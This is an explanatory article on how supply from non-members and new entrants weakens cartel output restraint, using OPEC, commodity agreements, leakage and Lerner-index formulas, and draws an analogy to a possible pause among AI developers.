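# Outside Producers and New Entrants: How Supply from Non-Members Undermines Output Restraint

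## Restraint agreements and the producers outside them

Under an output restraint, a group of producers limits what it makes or sells. The aim is usually to raise prices, but it can also be something else, such as safety. The group rarely includes every producer. Outsiders can sell more while members sell less, and new producers can enter the market. Economists who study cartels, which are groups of sellers that agree to limit competition among themselves, have long asked whether restraint can survive this outside supply. The same question has recently come up about artificial intelligence.

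### Quotas, export controls and pauses

The best-known cartel is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which five oil-exporting countries founded in 1960. Since 2016 it has coordinated output with Russia and other producers in a wider group called OPEC+. The group sets quotas that limit how much each country may pump. Xinhua's *OPEC+ to maintain oil output for 3rd consecutive month in December* (2026) gives the combined quota of seven of the countries for December 2026 as about 31.01 million barrels a day (mb/d), including 10.48 mb/d for Saudi Arabia, 9.95 for Russia and 4.43 for Iraq. OPEC+ produced about 46 percent of the world's crude oil in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026), so more than half came from countries outside the group. Recent agreements also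 exempt three members, Iran, Venezuela and Libya, from quotas.

A commodity agreement is a treaty among governments, usually of exporting countries and sometimes of importing countries too. Each exporting government limits its country's exports, which are easier to police than the output of thousands of mines or farms. The International Tin Agreements, which ran from 1956 until they collapsed in 1985, used export controls. Such agreements can raise prices substantially. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of empirical research on cartels, reports that tea prices rose 80 percent in 1933 after producers re-established their agreement. A rubber cartel that ran from 1923 to 1928 charged a markup of 400 percent over marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit.

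A pause by AI developers would be an agreed or declared halt to training or releasing AI models above some level of capability. In 2026 the industry has mostly discussed milder measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the leading developers, proposed that AI companies improve their models more slowly, but added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, moves to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. His second essay on the subject includes a legislated speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

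On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a more modest agreement, a White House accord of voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards. Auditors and standards could eventually support a limit on output, but they do not themselves limit it, so for now the comparison with a cartel quota applies only to a pause that developers might agree to.

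### Four sources of excess supply

A member is a producer that has accepted the output limit. All other producers make up the fringe. White's *Monopoly and Dominant Firms* sets out the textbook model, in which fringe producers are small and take the market price as given. Each expands until making one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. A new entrant is a fringe producer that was not producing when the restraint began. By these definitions, Iran, Venezuela and Libya count as fringe while their exemptions last, whatever organisation they belong to.

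When members announce cuts and the market stays well supplied, the cause may be cheating by members or supply from producers outside the agreement. Cheating is the more obvious explanation. A cheating member remains in the agreement but sells more than its quota, often in secret. Economists have written at length about the remedies, which are monitoring and punishment. These remedies do not apply to outside producers, which never agreed to limit their output.

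A member can also leave openly. Qatar left OPEC in 2019, Ecuador in 2020 and Angola in 2024, according to the energy research firm Enerdata. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which had wanted a higher quota to match its expanded capacity, followed on May 1, 2026. Each departure shrinks the group and adds a producer to the fringe outside it. By the EIA's figures, OPEC+ without the UAE would have had about 42 percent of world crude output in 2025 instead of 46 percent. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UAE pumped 470,000 barrels a day more than its old quota would have allowed, though the UAE's state oil company disputes the data. One analyst attributed the increase mainly to the country's willingness to take risks in exporting during the Iran war, so the departure may explain only part of it. The dispute over capacity has continued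 since the UAE left. AFP's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) reports that on November 29 the remaining countries postponed a decision on how much capacity each of them has.

Existing producers outside the agreement can expand. US oil output has grown by more than 8 mb/d since 2015, and the OPEC+ share of world crude fell from about 53 percent when the group formed to 46 percent, as The National (2026) reported. Outside growth explains only part of that fall, because several members were cutting their own output from April 2023 onward, which lowers the members' share even if output elsewhere stays the same.

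The remaining source of outside supply is new entrants. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices and limit output in the nineteenth century, but each arrangement collapsed within a year or two. Levenstein concluded that barriers to entry were too low for any scheme to last. Whether new supply counts as entry or as expansion by an existing outsider can depend on whether one counts companies or countries. Shale oil came from a country that already produced oil, but some of the companies producing it were new entrants.

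"Outside supply" means the output that comes from departures, expansion and entry. Studies seem at first to disagree about how much it matters compared with cheating. In the nineteen case studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, entry was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of the episodes and cheating in fewer than a tenth. In two samples of international cartels that Eckbo published in 1976, cheating and disagreement ended more cartels than entry and substitute products did. The shares were 44 percent against 26 percent in the sample of 23 episodes, and 59 percent against 41 percent in the sample of 29.

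Much of this conflict comes from how the studies classify causes. Eckbo's category combines cheating with disputes over market shares. In the case studies, such bargaining problems ended about a quarter of the episodes. Together with cheating, they account for roughly a third, about the same share as entry. The case-study count of entry is probably also low, because Levenstein and Suslow recorded a bargaining problem when members invited an entrant to join and the talks failed. None of these samples is random, since many cartels are secret and historians prefer to study successful ones. Still, outside supply seems about as serious a threat as cheating and disputes among members. The threat also tends to grow over time, because a lasting high price gives outsiders longer to respond.

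### Why outsiders gain from a restraint they do not share

Suppose ten producers of the same metal each sell 100 tonnes a month at a cost of $30 a tonne. The price is $40, so each earns $1,000 a month. Every 16 tonnes withdrawn from the market raises the price by $1. Eight of the ten now agree to cut their output by a fifth, to 80 tonnes each, which withdraws 160 tonnes and raises the price to $50. Each producer now earns $20 a tonne, so a member makes $1,600, while an outsider still selling 100 tonnes makes $2,000.

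Everyone has gained, but the outsiders gained $1,000 each and the members $600, even though only the members cut output. Economists call what the outsiders do free-riding, and their larger gain gives every member a reason to leave. A member that went back to 100 tonnes would lower the price to $48.75 but still raise its own profit to $1,875. In this example, leaving raises a member's profit however many members remain, although if all of them left, each would be back at $1,000.

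So far, the outside producers have kept their output constant. The table adds cases in which they expand output or new producers enter the market. Leakage is the share of the members' cut that outside producers replace.

| Situation | Leakage | Price per tonne | Profit of a member | Profit of an original outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | none | $40.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Eight cut to 80 tonnes, two stay at 100 | 0% | $50.00 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
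| Eight cut, the two expand to 120 each | 25% | $47.50 | $1,400 | $2,100 |
| Eight cut, the two stay at 100, newcomers add 120 in all | 75% | $42.50 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| Eight cut, the two stay at 100, newcomers add 160 in all | 100% | $40.00 | $800 | $1,000 |

At 75 percent leakage, a member earns the same as it would have with no agreement, even though buyers still pay $2.50 more. Beyond that point, members earn less than they would have without the agreement, while outside producers benefit from the higher price.

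The outsider's advantage does not depend on these particular numbers. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues proved that when all firms have the same costs and outsiders take the price as given, an outsider always earns more than a member. An outsider could copy a member's output and earn a member's profit. But at that output the price is above the cost of one more unit, so the outsider earns even more by producing more. George Stigler noticed the same difficulty with mergers in 1950, writing that a promoter could expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

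A member that leaves a cartel sells more, which lowers the price for every producer, including itself. When there are few firms, it can lose more from the lower price than it gains from the extra sales, so it has reason to stay. d'Aspremont and colleagues showed that with a finite number of identical firms, there is always a stable cartel, meaning one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. But the stable cartel may have little effect on the price. In their worked example, it has three members in any industry of at least four firms. With ten firms, their equations imply that those three would raise the price only about 2 percent above the competitive level. A cartel of eight would raise it by 19 percent, but each member would gain by leaving.

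In the model, firms cannot pay one another to stay in the cartel, and their number is fixed, so there are no new entrants. Real members differ in cost and size, and a very large one may restrict output alone because its own output affects the price. The free-rider advantage also depends on outsiders being small. When outsiders are large enough to consider their own effect on the price, members of a small cartel earn more than outsiders in the simplest models, but members of a cartel that covers eight in ten firms do not.

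### What governs the size of the outside response

These calculations depend mainly on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. In the example, purchases fall 16 percent when the price rises 25 percent, so the elasticity is about 0.64. The lower this figure, the more the price rises for each tonne members hold back. The elasticity of fringe supply is the percentage by which outsiders' output rises when the price rises by one percent. The two outsiders who went from 100 to 120 tonnes, at a price almost 19 percent higher, had an elasticity slightly above one. A higher elasticity of fringe supply is worse for members. It also depends on how long outsiders have had to respond, since a new mine takes years to open and an idle one may take weeks to reopen.

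In AI the product is a model, and a pause would limit the model's capability. The closest equivalent to a mine or an oilfield is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Compute comes from large numbers of specialised chips, and a developer that cannot get enough of them cannot expand much, however attractive the market becomes. The finished model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training. Most leading US developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, and the copies cannot be recalled under a later agreement.

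An outsider to an AI pause would gain customers and time to catch up while the members stood still, rather than a higher price per tonne. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 AI company staff, describes the resulting intense competitive pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone. The slowdown proposals of September 2026 therefore rely on mutual collaboration and some government regulation, as Huamani and Chan observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

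### Defeat, or a higher price for restraint

Whether outside supply defeats an agreement or only reduces its benefits depends on how much leakage there is and what the agreement is for. In the metal example, 25 percent leakage costs each member $200, but the agreement is still well worth having. At 75 percent, the members have nothing left to gain, so the agreement has failed as a way of making money. But the market still carries 40 tonnes less metal than before, which would be a partial success if the aim was to reduce production, perhaps because smelting poisons a river. If the aim was to stop anyone from making a dangerous alloy, a single outsider with the recipe could be enough to defeat it.

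The same disagreement appears in the AI debate. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those objecting that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts that outsiders matter but concludes that US companies can slow by up to the size of their lead over Chinese developers. On his view, how much outside supply limits restraint depends on how large the lead is and how quickly outsiders would close it.

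## How outside supply weakens members' hold on price

In a commodity market, the members' share of sales gives the size of the fringe, and the elasticity of fringe supply measures how strongly it responds to price. Together with the elasticity of demand, these determine the highest markup over cost that members can profitably charge and how much of a cut in members' output the fringe replaces.

### Residual demand

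In the metal market described earlier, buyers buy 16 tonnes less for each $1 rise in price. If the two outsiders never changed their output, the eight members could withhold 16 tonnes to raise the price by $1. But when the price rose by $7.50, the outsiders expanded from 200 to 240 tonnes, or about 5.3 tonnes for each dollar. Members therefore have to withhold about 21.3 tonnes (16 + 5.3) for each $1 rise.

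Residual demand is the amount left for members at a given price after outsiders have sold all they want to sell. At $40, the price before the cut, it is 800 tonnes. At $47.50, buyers want 880 tonnes and outsiders supply 240, which leaves 640 for members.

The same reasoning works for any market. Let S be the members' share of total sales, eD the elasticity of demand and eS the elasticity of fringe supply, and suppose the price rises by one percent. Buyers cut their purchases by eD percent. Outsiders raise their output by eS percent, but they make up only a share 1 − S of the market, so their extra output equals eS(1 − S) percent of total sales. Members lose the sum of the two. Since members make only a share S of all sales, the loss is larger as a percentage of their own sales:

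Elasticity of residual demand = (eD + eS(1 − S)) / S

If members hold half the market and the elasticities of total demand and outside supply are both 0.5, the elasticity of demand for members' output is 1.5. A one percent price rise then reduces total purchases by only 0.5 percent but members' sales by 1.5 percent.

### The markup members can charge

The Lerner index measures market power as the gap between price and marginal cost, divided by price. It is zero when price equals marginal cost and approaches one as marginal cost becomes small relative to price.

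A group that wants the highest joint profit keeps raising its price until a further rise gains nothing. Raising the price by one percent earns members one percent more on every unit they still sell, but it costs them the profit margin on the units they no longer sell. The gain and the loss are equal when the Lerner index is one divided by the elasticity of residual demand. William Landes and Richard Posner set out the resulting formula in a 1981 article on market power in antitrust cases:

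Lerner index = S / (eD + eS(1 − S))

The table applies it to three markets in which the elasticity of demand is 0.5. The prices assume a marginal cost of $30.

| Market | Members' share (S) | Elasticity of fringe supply (eS) | Elasticity of residual demand | Lerner index | Price | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | $90 | 33% |
| Larger fringe | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.35 | $46 | 41% |
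| More responsive fringe | 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.33 | $45 | 67% |

Members can lose as much pricing power when outsiders respond more strongly to price as when outsiders gain market share. In the baseline market, members charge three times their marginal cost, a markup of twice that cost. If their share falls from 50 to 30 percent, the markup shrinks to about half of marginal cost. It ends up slightly smaller still if they keep their 50 percent share but outsiders respond four times as strongly. With both changes, the Lerner index would be only 0.16. A group that watches only its market share can therefore lose much of its power without noticing, which is one reason economists have studied how quickly US shale producers respond to prices.

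The share S in the formula is the members' share at the price they end up charging. That share usually falls as the price rises, so the share a group holds before it restrains output will overstate its power. The formula also fails when residual demand is inelastic. For a single seller with no fringe and an elasticity of demand of 0.5, it gives a Lerner index of 2, which is impossible because the gap between price and cost cannot exceed the price. Such a seller would keep raising its price, since each increase brings in more revenue from fewer units, until buyers became more sensitive to price. Where buyers have few alternatives, the fringe may be the main limit on the price.

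### How much of a cut outsiders replace

Leakage follows from the same steps. When members cut output, the price rises until lower purchases and higher outside output together make up for the cut. For each one percent rise in price, purchases fall by eD percent of total sales and outside output rises by eS(1 − S) percent of total sales. Outsiders therefore replace this share of the cut:

Leakage = eS(1 − S) / (eD + eS(1 − S))

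In the metal example, members start with 80 percent of the market, the elasticity of demand is 0.64, and the elasticity of fringe supply is about 1.07. The formula gives 25 percent, the same figure as we get by counting the tonnes.

Outsiders replace 33 percent of a cut in the baseline market (0.25 divided by 0.75) and 67 percent when the fringe is more responsive (1 divided by 1.5). Leakage and markup do not always move together, though. Members can charge almost the same markup with the larger fringe as with the more responsive one, but leakage is 41 percent in the first market and 67 percent in the second. With the larger fringe, members have little power mainly because they hold only 30 percent of the market, so even a deep cut in their output is small compared with the whole market, although most of that cut reaches buyers. Members facing the responsive fringe can make a large cut, but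 outsiders replace most of it. Sellers who care only about price would find the two situations about equally bad, while a group that wanted less of the product made would much prefer the larger, slower fringe.

Leakage, the share of members' cut that outsiders replace, stays below 100 percent as long as buyers respond to price at all and the elasticity of fringe supply is finite. If buyers do respond, outsiders can replace the whole cut only if they can supply unlimited extra amounts at the old price, for example because any number of newcomers can enter at the same cost. Existing outside producers with rising costs therefore weaken a restraint without fully cancelling it.

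### Salant's model of exhaustible resources

In these calculations, outsiders can keep producing at the higher rate forever, but an oil producer has limited reserves, so each barrel it sells today is one it cannot sell later. Salant (1976), in *Exhaustible resources and industrial structure*, applied this limit to a cartel that owns large reserves and faces many small owners. He found that outsiders take a disproportionate share of the extra profit the cartel creates, and that the cartel eventually becomes the only supplier.

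Both results follow from the choice between selling now and waiting. If pumping costs nothing, a small owner gains by waiting when the price is rising faster than the rate of interest, and by selling at once when it is rising more slowly. The price must therefore rise at exactly the rate of interest while outsiders are spreading out their sales. The cartel instead times its sales by marginal revenue, which is the price it gets for an additional barrel minus the resulting fall in earnings on its other barrels. Once the cartel is alone in the market, its marginal revenue rises at the rate of interest but the price rises more slowly. No outsider wants to hold oil in that period, so all of them sell out before it begins.

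Suppose, for example, that oil costs nothing to pump, the interest rate is 5 percent, and buyers would take 100 million barrels a year if oil were free and one million fewer for each dollar added to the price. The cartel owns 1,682 million barrels, about 70 percent of the total, and outsiders own the other 736 million. If all owners competed, the price would start at $12.40 and the oil would last about 42 years. With the cartel, the price starts at $20.90, but the cartel makes only 20 percent of the sales at first. Its sales then grow while the outsiders' sales shrink, until the outsiders run out after 20 years and the cartel sells alone for another 40.

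In today's money, the outsiders' profit is 68 percent higher than under competition, and the cartel's is 20 percent higher. The outsiders own less than a third of the oil but receive 59 percent of the added profit. d'Aspremont and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a market where nothing runs out, so it does not depend on depletion. It also occurs when all sellers consider their effect on price. Loury (1986), in *Theory of oiligopoly*, studied several such sellers with fixed reserves. Supply again became more concentrated over time, tending toward monopoly, and larger firms earned a lower return on their reserves.

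Outside producers do not always defeat a cartel's restraint. In Salant's model, they gain more per barrel from the restraint than members do, and their early sales replace part of the output the cartel withholds. But over the whole life of the resource, they sell exactly as much as they would have without the restraint, so a cartel that can wait long enough outlasts them.

This depends on outsiders having a fixed stock, but oil companies have kept finding more. World reserves changed little over about thirty years because new discoveries made up for extraction, according to James Smith (2009). Fifty years after Salant's article, producers outside OPEC still supply more than half of the world's crude oil, and there is no sign yet that they are running out.

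The result also changes when costs differ. *When OPEC Leads and the Fringe Follows* (Benchekroun, Elgersma and colleagues, 2026) models a cartel with low-cost oil, a fringe with higher-cost oil and a costly substitute that limits the price. The cartel and the fringe both sell at first. A cartel with large reserves still outlasts the fringe, but one with small reserves runs out first, and the fringe then supplies the market alone.

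Ulph and Folie pointed out in 1978 that a cartel can even earn less than its members would under competition. Under competition, low-cost producers would sell heavily in the early years and high-cost producers would wait. But outsiders expect a cartel to hold back, so they start early and take sales that the members would have made. Ulph and Folie showed in *Exhaustible resources and cartels* (1980) that when costs differ, forming a cartel can also reduce what outsiders earn from their reserves.

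### Estimates of OPEC's market power

Golombek, Irarrazabal and Ma (2018), in *OPEC's market power*, used quarterly oil data for 1986 to 2016 to estimate the model of a dominant group and a fringe, with OPEC as a single seller and all other producers as price takers. They concluded that OPEC had exercised market power, although growth in world income was the main driver of long-run oil prices.

Such estimates are difficult because price and output affect each other. A high price can come from strong demand or scarce supply, so comparing prices with sales is not enough to estimate either elasticity. In the working-paper version, which covers 1986 to 2009, Golombek, Irarrazabal and Ma (2015) jointly estimated equations for world demand, non-OPEC supply and the price that would maximise OPEC's profit. They used changes in world income and production costs to separate movements in demand from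 those in supply.

The paper estimates a long-run elasticity of demand of 0.34 and an elasticity of non-OPEC supply of 0.31. OPEC held about 40 percent of the market for most of the period. From these figures, the Landes and Posner formula gives a Lerner index of 0.76, which matches the paper's average. It also gives leakage of about 35 percent, meaning that if OPEC withheld 100 barrels, outsiders would replace about 35 and world consumption would fall by about 65. The Lerner index rose from 0.51 in 1986 to 0.82 in 1998. The whole increase came from OPEC's growing market share, because the model holds the elasticities constant.

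These numbers are indirect evidence of market power, because the Lerner index comes from putting the estimated elasticities and OPEC's market share into a formula that already assumes joint profit maximisation. The formula would give any group of producers a positive index, whether or not they coordinated. Golombek and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their model cannot represent a group with no market power.

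The better evidence for the dominant-group model comes from comparing it with a competitive model, in which OPEC takes the price as given. In the competitive model, the estimated elasticity of demand is practically zero and has the wrong sign, so buyers would appear not to respond to price. A formal test also failed to reject the dominant-group model, though this is weaker evidence than rejecting the competitive model would be. Together, the two results moderately support the view that OPEC held back output.

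A wide gap between the oil price and OPEC's production costs can reflect scarcity alone, so it does not by itself show that members are holding the price up. In the working paper's data, those costs rose from $2 a barrel in 1986 to $10 in 2009, in 1996 dollars, while the price was mostly between $15 and $25 until 1998. But in the example based on Salant's model, the competitive price was $12.40 even though pumping cost nothing.

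According to Benchekroun and colleagues, Asker and colleagues (2024) estimated that OPEC's market power has reduced cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by 67 billion tonnes by holding down world oil production. If that is roughly right, outsiders replaced only part of what OPEC withheld. The oil they supplied was often more expensive and dirtier. *OPEC, Unconventional Oil and Climate Change* (Benchekroun, van der Meijden and Withagen, 2020) found that OPEC's restraint allows producers of such oil to start before OPEC's own reserves are exhausted. In their model of the oil market, the harm from this early, dirtier production outweighs the benefit of slower extraction overall, so OPEC's market power adds to climate change.

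### Whether members act as one

The formulas treat the members as a single seller, so the share S should include only producers that actually hold back.

The evidence on whether OPEC acts as a cartel is mixed. Among the studies that Golombek and colleagues review, Griffin (1985) concluded that most OPEC countries acted as members of a cartel, while Spilimbergo (2001) found no support for a market-sharing cartel between 1983 and 1991, except in the case of Saudi Arabia. Smith (2005) placed OPEC's behaviour somewhere between a cartel and a market of a few large independent sellers.

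Golombek and colleagues repeated their estimate on the assumption that only Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE coordinated. Implied leakage rose from 35 percent to between 61 and 69 percent, depending on the costs assumed for the other OPEC countries. On these figures, if a small core cut output alone, producers outside it, including other OPEC members, would offset most of the cut.

The increase is probably too large, because the estimated elasticity of demand also fell, from 0.34 to 0.10, and buyers' sensitivity to price should not depend on which producers coordinate. If the demand elasticity is kept at 0.34, the other estimates for the core group imply leakage of about 40 percent. Most of the increase therefore comes from the lower estimate of demand elasticity, and the true size of the effect remains uncertain.

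### Whether outsiders take the price as given

A large outsider has a reason to expand less than a small one, because its extra output noticeably lowers the price of everything else it sells. A small outsider can ignore this effect. Suppose demand is a straight line and all outsiders have the same constant cost per tonne. If members withdraw 100 tonnes, a single large outsider that considers its effect on the price adds 50. Two such outsiders add 67 between them, and nine add 90. Price-taking outsiders would add the full 100. The leakage formula therefore overstates the response of a fringe of a few large producers.

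Salant justified the price-taking assumption by dividing a fixed outside stock among more and more firms until each was too small to affect the price. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona (2025), in *A cartel-fringe model in a nonrenewable resource economy with many fringe firms*, accept that argument for a very large number of firms. They criticise the common practice of modelling the whole fringe as one price-taking producer, because a producer that large would be irrational to ignore its effect on the price. In their own model, countless small firms draw on a shared deposit, and price-taking is a result instead of an assumption. For some costs and reserves, the cartel does best by selling nothing until those firms have emptied their deposit.

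Having many outside producers may not always justify the assumption that each takes the price as given. *On Price Taking Behaviour in a Non-renewable Resource Cartel-Fringe Game* (Benchekroun and Withagen, 2012) compares price-taking outsiders with outsiders that adjust their strategy as reserves change, and finds that the outcomes differ even when the number of outside firms becomes arbitrarily large. For oil, the price-taking assumption seems reasonable for the many private companies in the United States, but less so for a state company that controls most of a country's output.

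### Whether elasticities stay fixed

The elasticities in these formulas are averages over a period, and they can change. Golombek and colleagues split their data at 1998 and estimated a demand elasticity of 0.31 for the earlier years and 0.40 for the later ones, while non-OPEC supply became less responsive to price. Genc, who also treats OPEC as the dominant producer, found that buyers' response to crude prices almost doubled during the financial crisis.

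The choice of data and method matters at least as much. Golombek and colleagues' 2013 draft covers the same years as the 2015 version but reports an elasticity of demand of 0.39 and an elasticity of non-OPEC supply of 0.25. With a 40 percent OPEC share, those figures imply leakage of 28 percent instead of 35. Their estimates using the prices consumers pay for oil products, instead of the crude price, imply leakage of only 19 percent.

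Short-run estimates are no more settled. *Managing the Oil Market Under Misinformation* (2024) notes that Baumeister and Hamilton substantially reduced their earlier estimate in 2023, and that Herrera and Rangaraju (2020) traced most of the variation among recent studies to their assumptions and model design. Leakage for oil is therefore better read as a range, perhaps a fifth to two fifths if OPEC acts together.

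Time makes the largest difference. Over a few months, drivers keep their cars and outsiders can pump little more than their existing wells allow. Suppose that over this period the elasticity of demand is 0.1, the elasticity of fringe supply is 0.05 and members hold 40 percent of the market. A one percent cut by members would raise the price by about 3 percent, so their revenue would rise. With the long-run elasticities in the 2015 working paper, the same cut raises the price by only 0.76 percent, and revenue falls. A group that judges its power by the first few months can set a price that will not last, because buyers will use less and outsiders will produce more over the following years.

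## Outside supply that takes years to build: oil after 1973 and 1979

OPEC's experience after 1973 shows that outside producers and buyers can be slow to respond to higher prices, but that their response can eventually be large. The inflation-adjusted price of oil more than tripled in 1973–74, when OPEC governments took control of pricing from the international oil companies and Arab producers embargoed the United States. It doubled again in 1979–80, after the Iranian revolution. Despite the higher price, OPEC's members pumped as much oil in 1979 as in 1973, but by 1985 their output had fallen by almost half.

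### Where the new oil came from

Producers outside OPEC added 7.74 mb/d of crude oil between 1973 and 1979 and another 5.56 mb/d between 1979 and 1985, according to Ismail's *Shifting Production Trends Point to More Oil from OPEC* (1994). Ismail worked for OPEC, but the US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2004) gives similar increases of 7.04 and 5.71 mb/d. The US figures count Ecuador and Gabon as outsiders, although both belonged to OPEC at the time. This has little effect on the totals, because the *Monthly Energy Review* (2018) shows the two countries' combined output growing by less than 0.1 mb/d between 1973 and 1985.

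The table breaks down the US agency's figures.

| Change in crude output (mb/d) | 1973–79 | 1979–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | +3.1 | +0.2 |
| China | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Britain and Norway | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Mexico | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Egypt | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| United States | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| Canada | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| All other outsiders | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Total | +7.0 | +5.7 |

Both series include communist countries, and two of them, the Soviet Union and China, supplied 4.1 of the 7.0 mb/d that outsiders added before 1979. The CIA's *International Energy Statistical Review* implies an increase of 4.0 mb/d for all communist countries together.

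*Non-OPEC Oil Production* (Borg 1990), a report from a US national laboratory, reasonably counts the Soviet Union and China among outside producers, because a country that meets its own demand does not compete for imports and because the Soviet Union exported oil to earn foreign currency. But state planners set output in both countries, so their growth is little evidence of how private companies respond to price. Without them, outside producers added only 3.0 mb/d in the first period and 5.1 mb/d in the second. Growth then appears to speed up rather than slow down, and one would expect it to speed up if new fields take years to develop.

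Britain produced almost no oil in 1975 and 2.5 mb/d in 1985. MERIP's *Restructuring the World Energy Industry* (1984) attributes this rapid growth largely to the British government's decision not to limit output. Mexico increased its output about sixfold between 1973 and 1982, partly to repay its foreign debt.

Alaska's growth is not visible in the US total because output was falling in the other states. Gately (1986), in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*, calculated that US output in 1985 was about 7 percent below its 1970 peak, but would have been 25 percent below it without Alaska. He was also struck by how many small producers expanded. Brazil, Egypt, India, Malaysia and Oman doubled their output between 1979 and 1985, to a total of 3 mb/d.

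### From discovery to first oil

The American companies Atlantic Richfield and Humble Oil announced on March 13, 1968, that they had discovered the Prudhoe Bay field on Alaska's Arctic coast, according to PBS. Geologists estimated that it held nearly 10 billion barrels, more than any other field in North America. To sell the oil, the companies needed a pipeline across Alaska to the port of Valdez. That October, they formed a consortium with British Petroleum (BP) to build one. A feasibility study that year estimated that a line carrying 1.2 mb/d would cost $1.046 billion, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned from Constructing the Trans-Alaska Oil Pipeline* (1978).

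Native land claims and environmental law delayed the Trans-Alaska pipeline for years. On November 16, 1973, a month after the Arab embargo began, Congress approved the pipeline and freed the Interior Department from further environmental review, according to EBSCO's *Trans-Alaska Pipeline System (TAPS)*. Work began in April 1974. Oil entered the pipeline on June 20, 1977, according to Hobson's *How Spiro Agnew helped save the Trans-Alaska project* (2017). By that December the pipeline had cost about $7.9 billion, more than seven times the 1968 estimate.

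The entry lag was therefore more than nine years from the discovery, but less than four from the 1973 price shock. The shorter figure understates how long an outsider that started looking for oil in late 1973 would have needed, because these companies had already found the field and planned the pipeline when the price rose.

The North Sea followed a similar timetable. BP discovered Forties, the first large oilfield in British waters, in 1970, was already building the platforms when prices jumped, and began production in 1975. Britain's output averaged 12,000 barrels a day that year and reached 768,000 two years later, as Forties expanded and other fields opened.

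Oil from such places needed far more capital than OPEC's did. In *Oil Resource Wealth of the Middle East* (1992), the MIT economist Morris Adelman estimated that adding a barrel a day of capacity in the North Sea cost about $10,000 in the mid-1980s, compared with roughly $200 in Saudi Arabia. At the North Sea rate, a field producing 500,000 barrels a day, about as much as Forties at its peak, would need $5 billion.

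Later projects were not always faster. Oil companies discovered the Endicott field off Alaska's north coast in 1978, when the pipeline from nearby Prudhoe Bay was already running. Borg reports that they scheduled it to reach 100,000 barrels a day in 1988, at a cost of $1.1 billion.

Adelman objects that such long delays are not typical of the oil industry, because most of the reserves that companies add in any year are in fields already operating, and drilling a well in the United States takes about two weeks. This is a fair point about established regions, but after 1973 the largest of those outside OPEC, the United States without Alaska, was in decline, and the government controlled domestic oil prices until 1981. Most of the growth outside the communist countries came from regions where companies first had to build platforms, pipelines and terminals.

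The delay also misled forecasters in both directions. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in March 1974 that Arab producers could not keep the price at $10 for long even if they cut their output to zero. Gately's review found that most analysts in 1974–75 expected outside supply to grow faster than it did. By 1976–78 they had seen little response, and most concluded that OPEC could sustain its price.

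In 1980–81 a Stanford University forum compared ten leading models of the oil market. All but one underestimated how much output outside OPEC could grow in the near term. That output rose 15 percent between 1980 and 1985. OPEC had doubled its price just as the investments of the previous decade were beginning to produce oil.

### Why outsiders kept pumping

The real price of oil fell by nearly 40 percent between 1981 and 1985, yet output from outside producers rose every year. Gately argues that companies had by then committed too much money to stop. Economists call such spending sunk, because a company cannot recover it by closing the field.

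Under Adelman's rules of thumb, a company deciding whether to spend $10,000 on capacity to pump one barrel a day can expect running costs of about 5 percent of the investment each year and a 10 percent annual decline in output. If it wants a gross return of 21 percent, it needs 36 percent of its investment back each year. That is $3,600, or just under $10 for each of the year's 365 barrels.

After the company has spent the money, only the running costs affect its decision to keep pumping. At 5 percent, they are $500 a year, or $1.37 a barrel. The company would not develop this field if it expected a price of $9, but once the field was built, it would keep pumping at $2. Actual running costs were often higher. In US government data, they were $4.76 a barrel for large companies in the late 1980s, still only about a third of the price.

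Adelman thinks people overstate the importance of low running costs. An owner who expects demand to recover will not empty a field at a very low price, so prices need not fall all the way to running costs. His argument is about how far prices can fall and does not imply that outsiders will close their fields early in a downturn.

The years after prices collapsed in 1986 are a better test of the effect of sunk costs than the growth up to 1985. Before the collapse, the real price stayed at least twice its pre-1973 level even after it declined, so companies may have started new fields simply because they expected a profit. British output was 2.53 mb/d in 1985, 2.54 in 1986 and 2.41 in 1987, while Norway's rose from 0.79 to 1.02. Alaska supplied a quarter of US oil in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Alaska, the Pipeline Has Paid Off*. Total US output fell by 0.6 mb/d from 1985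 to 1987, so some outside producers cut back, but outside output as a whole kept growing until 1988.

Without new investment, output from existing fields eventually falls. At a decline of 10 percent a year, it halves in about six and a half years. A cartel that pushed the price low enough to stop all new outside investment would still wait that long for outside supply to halve.

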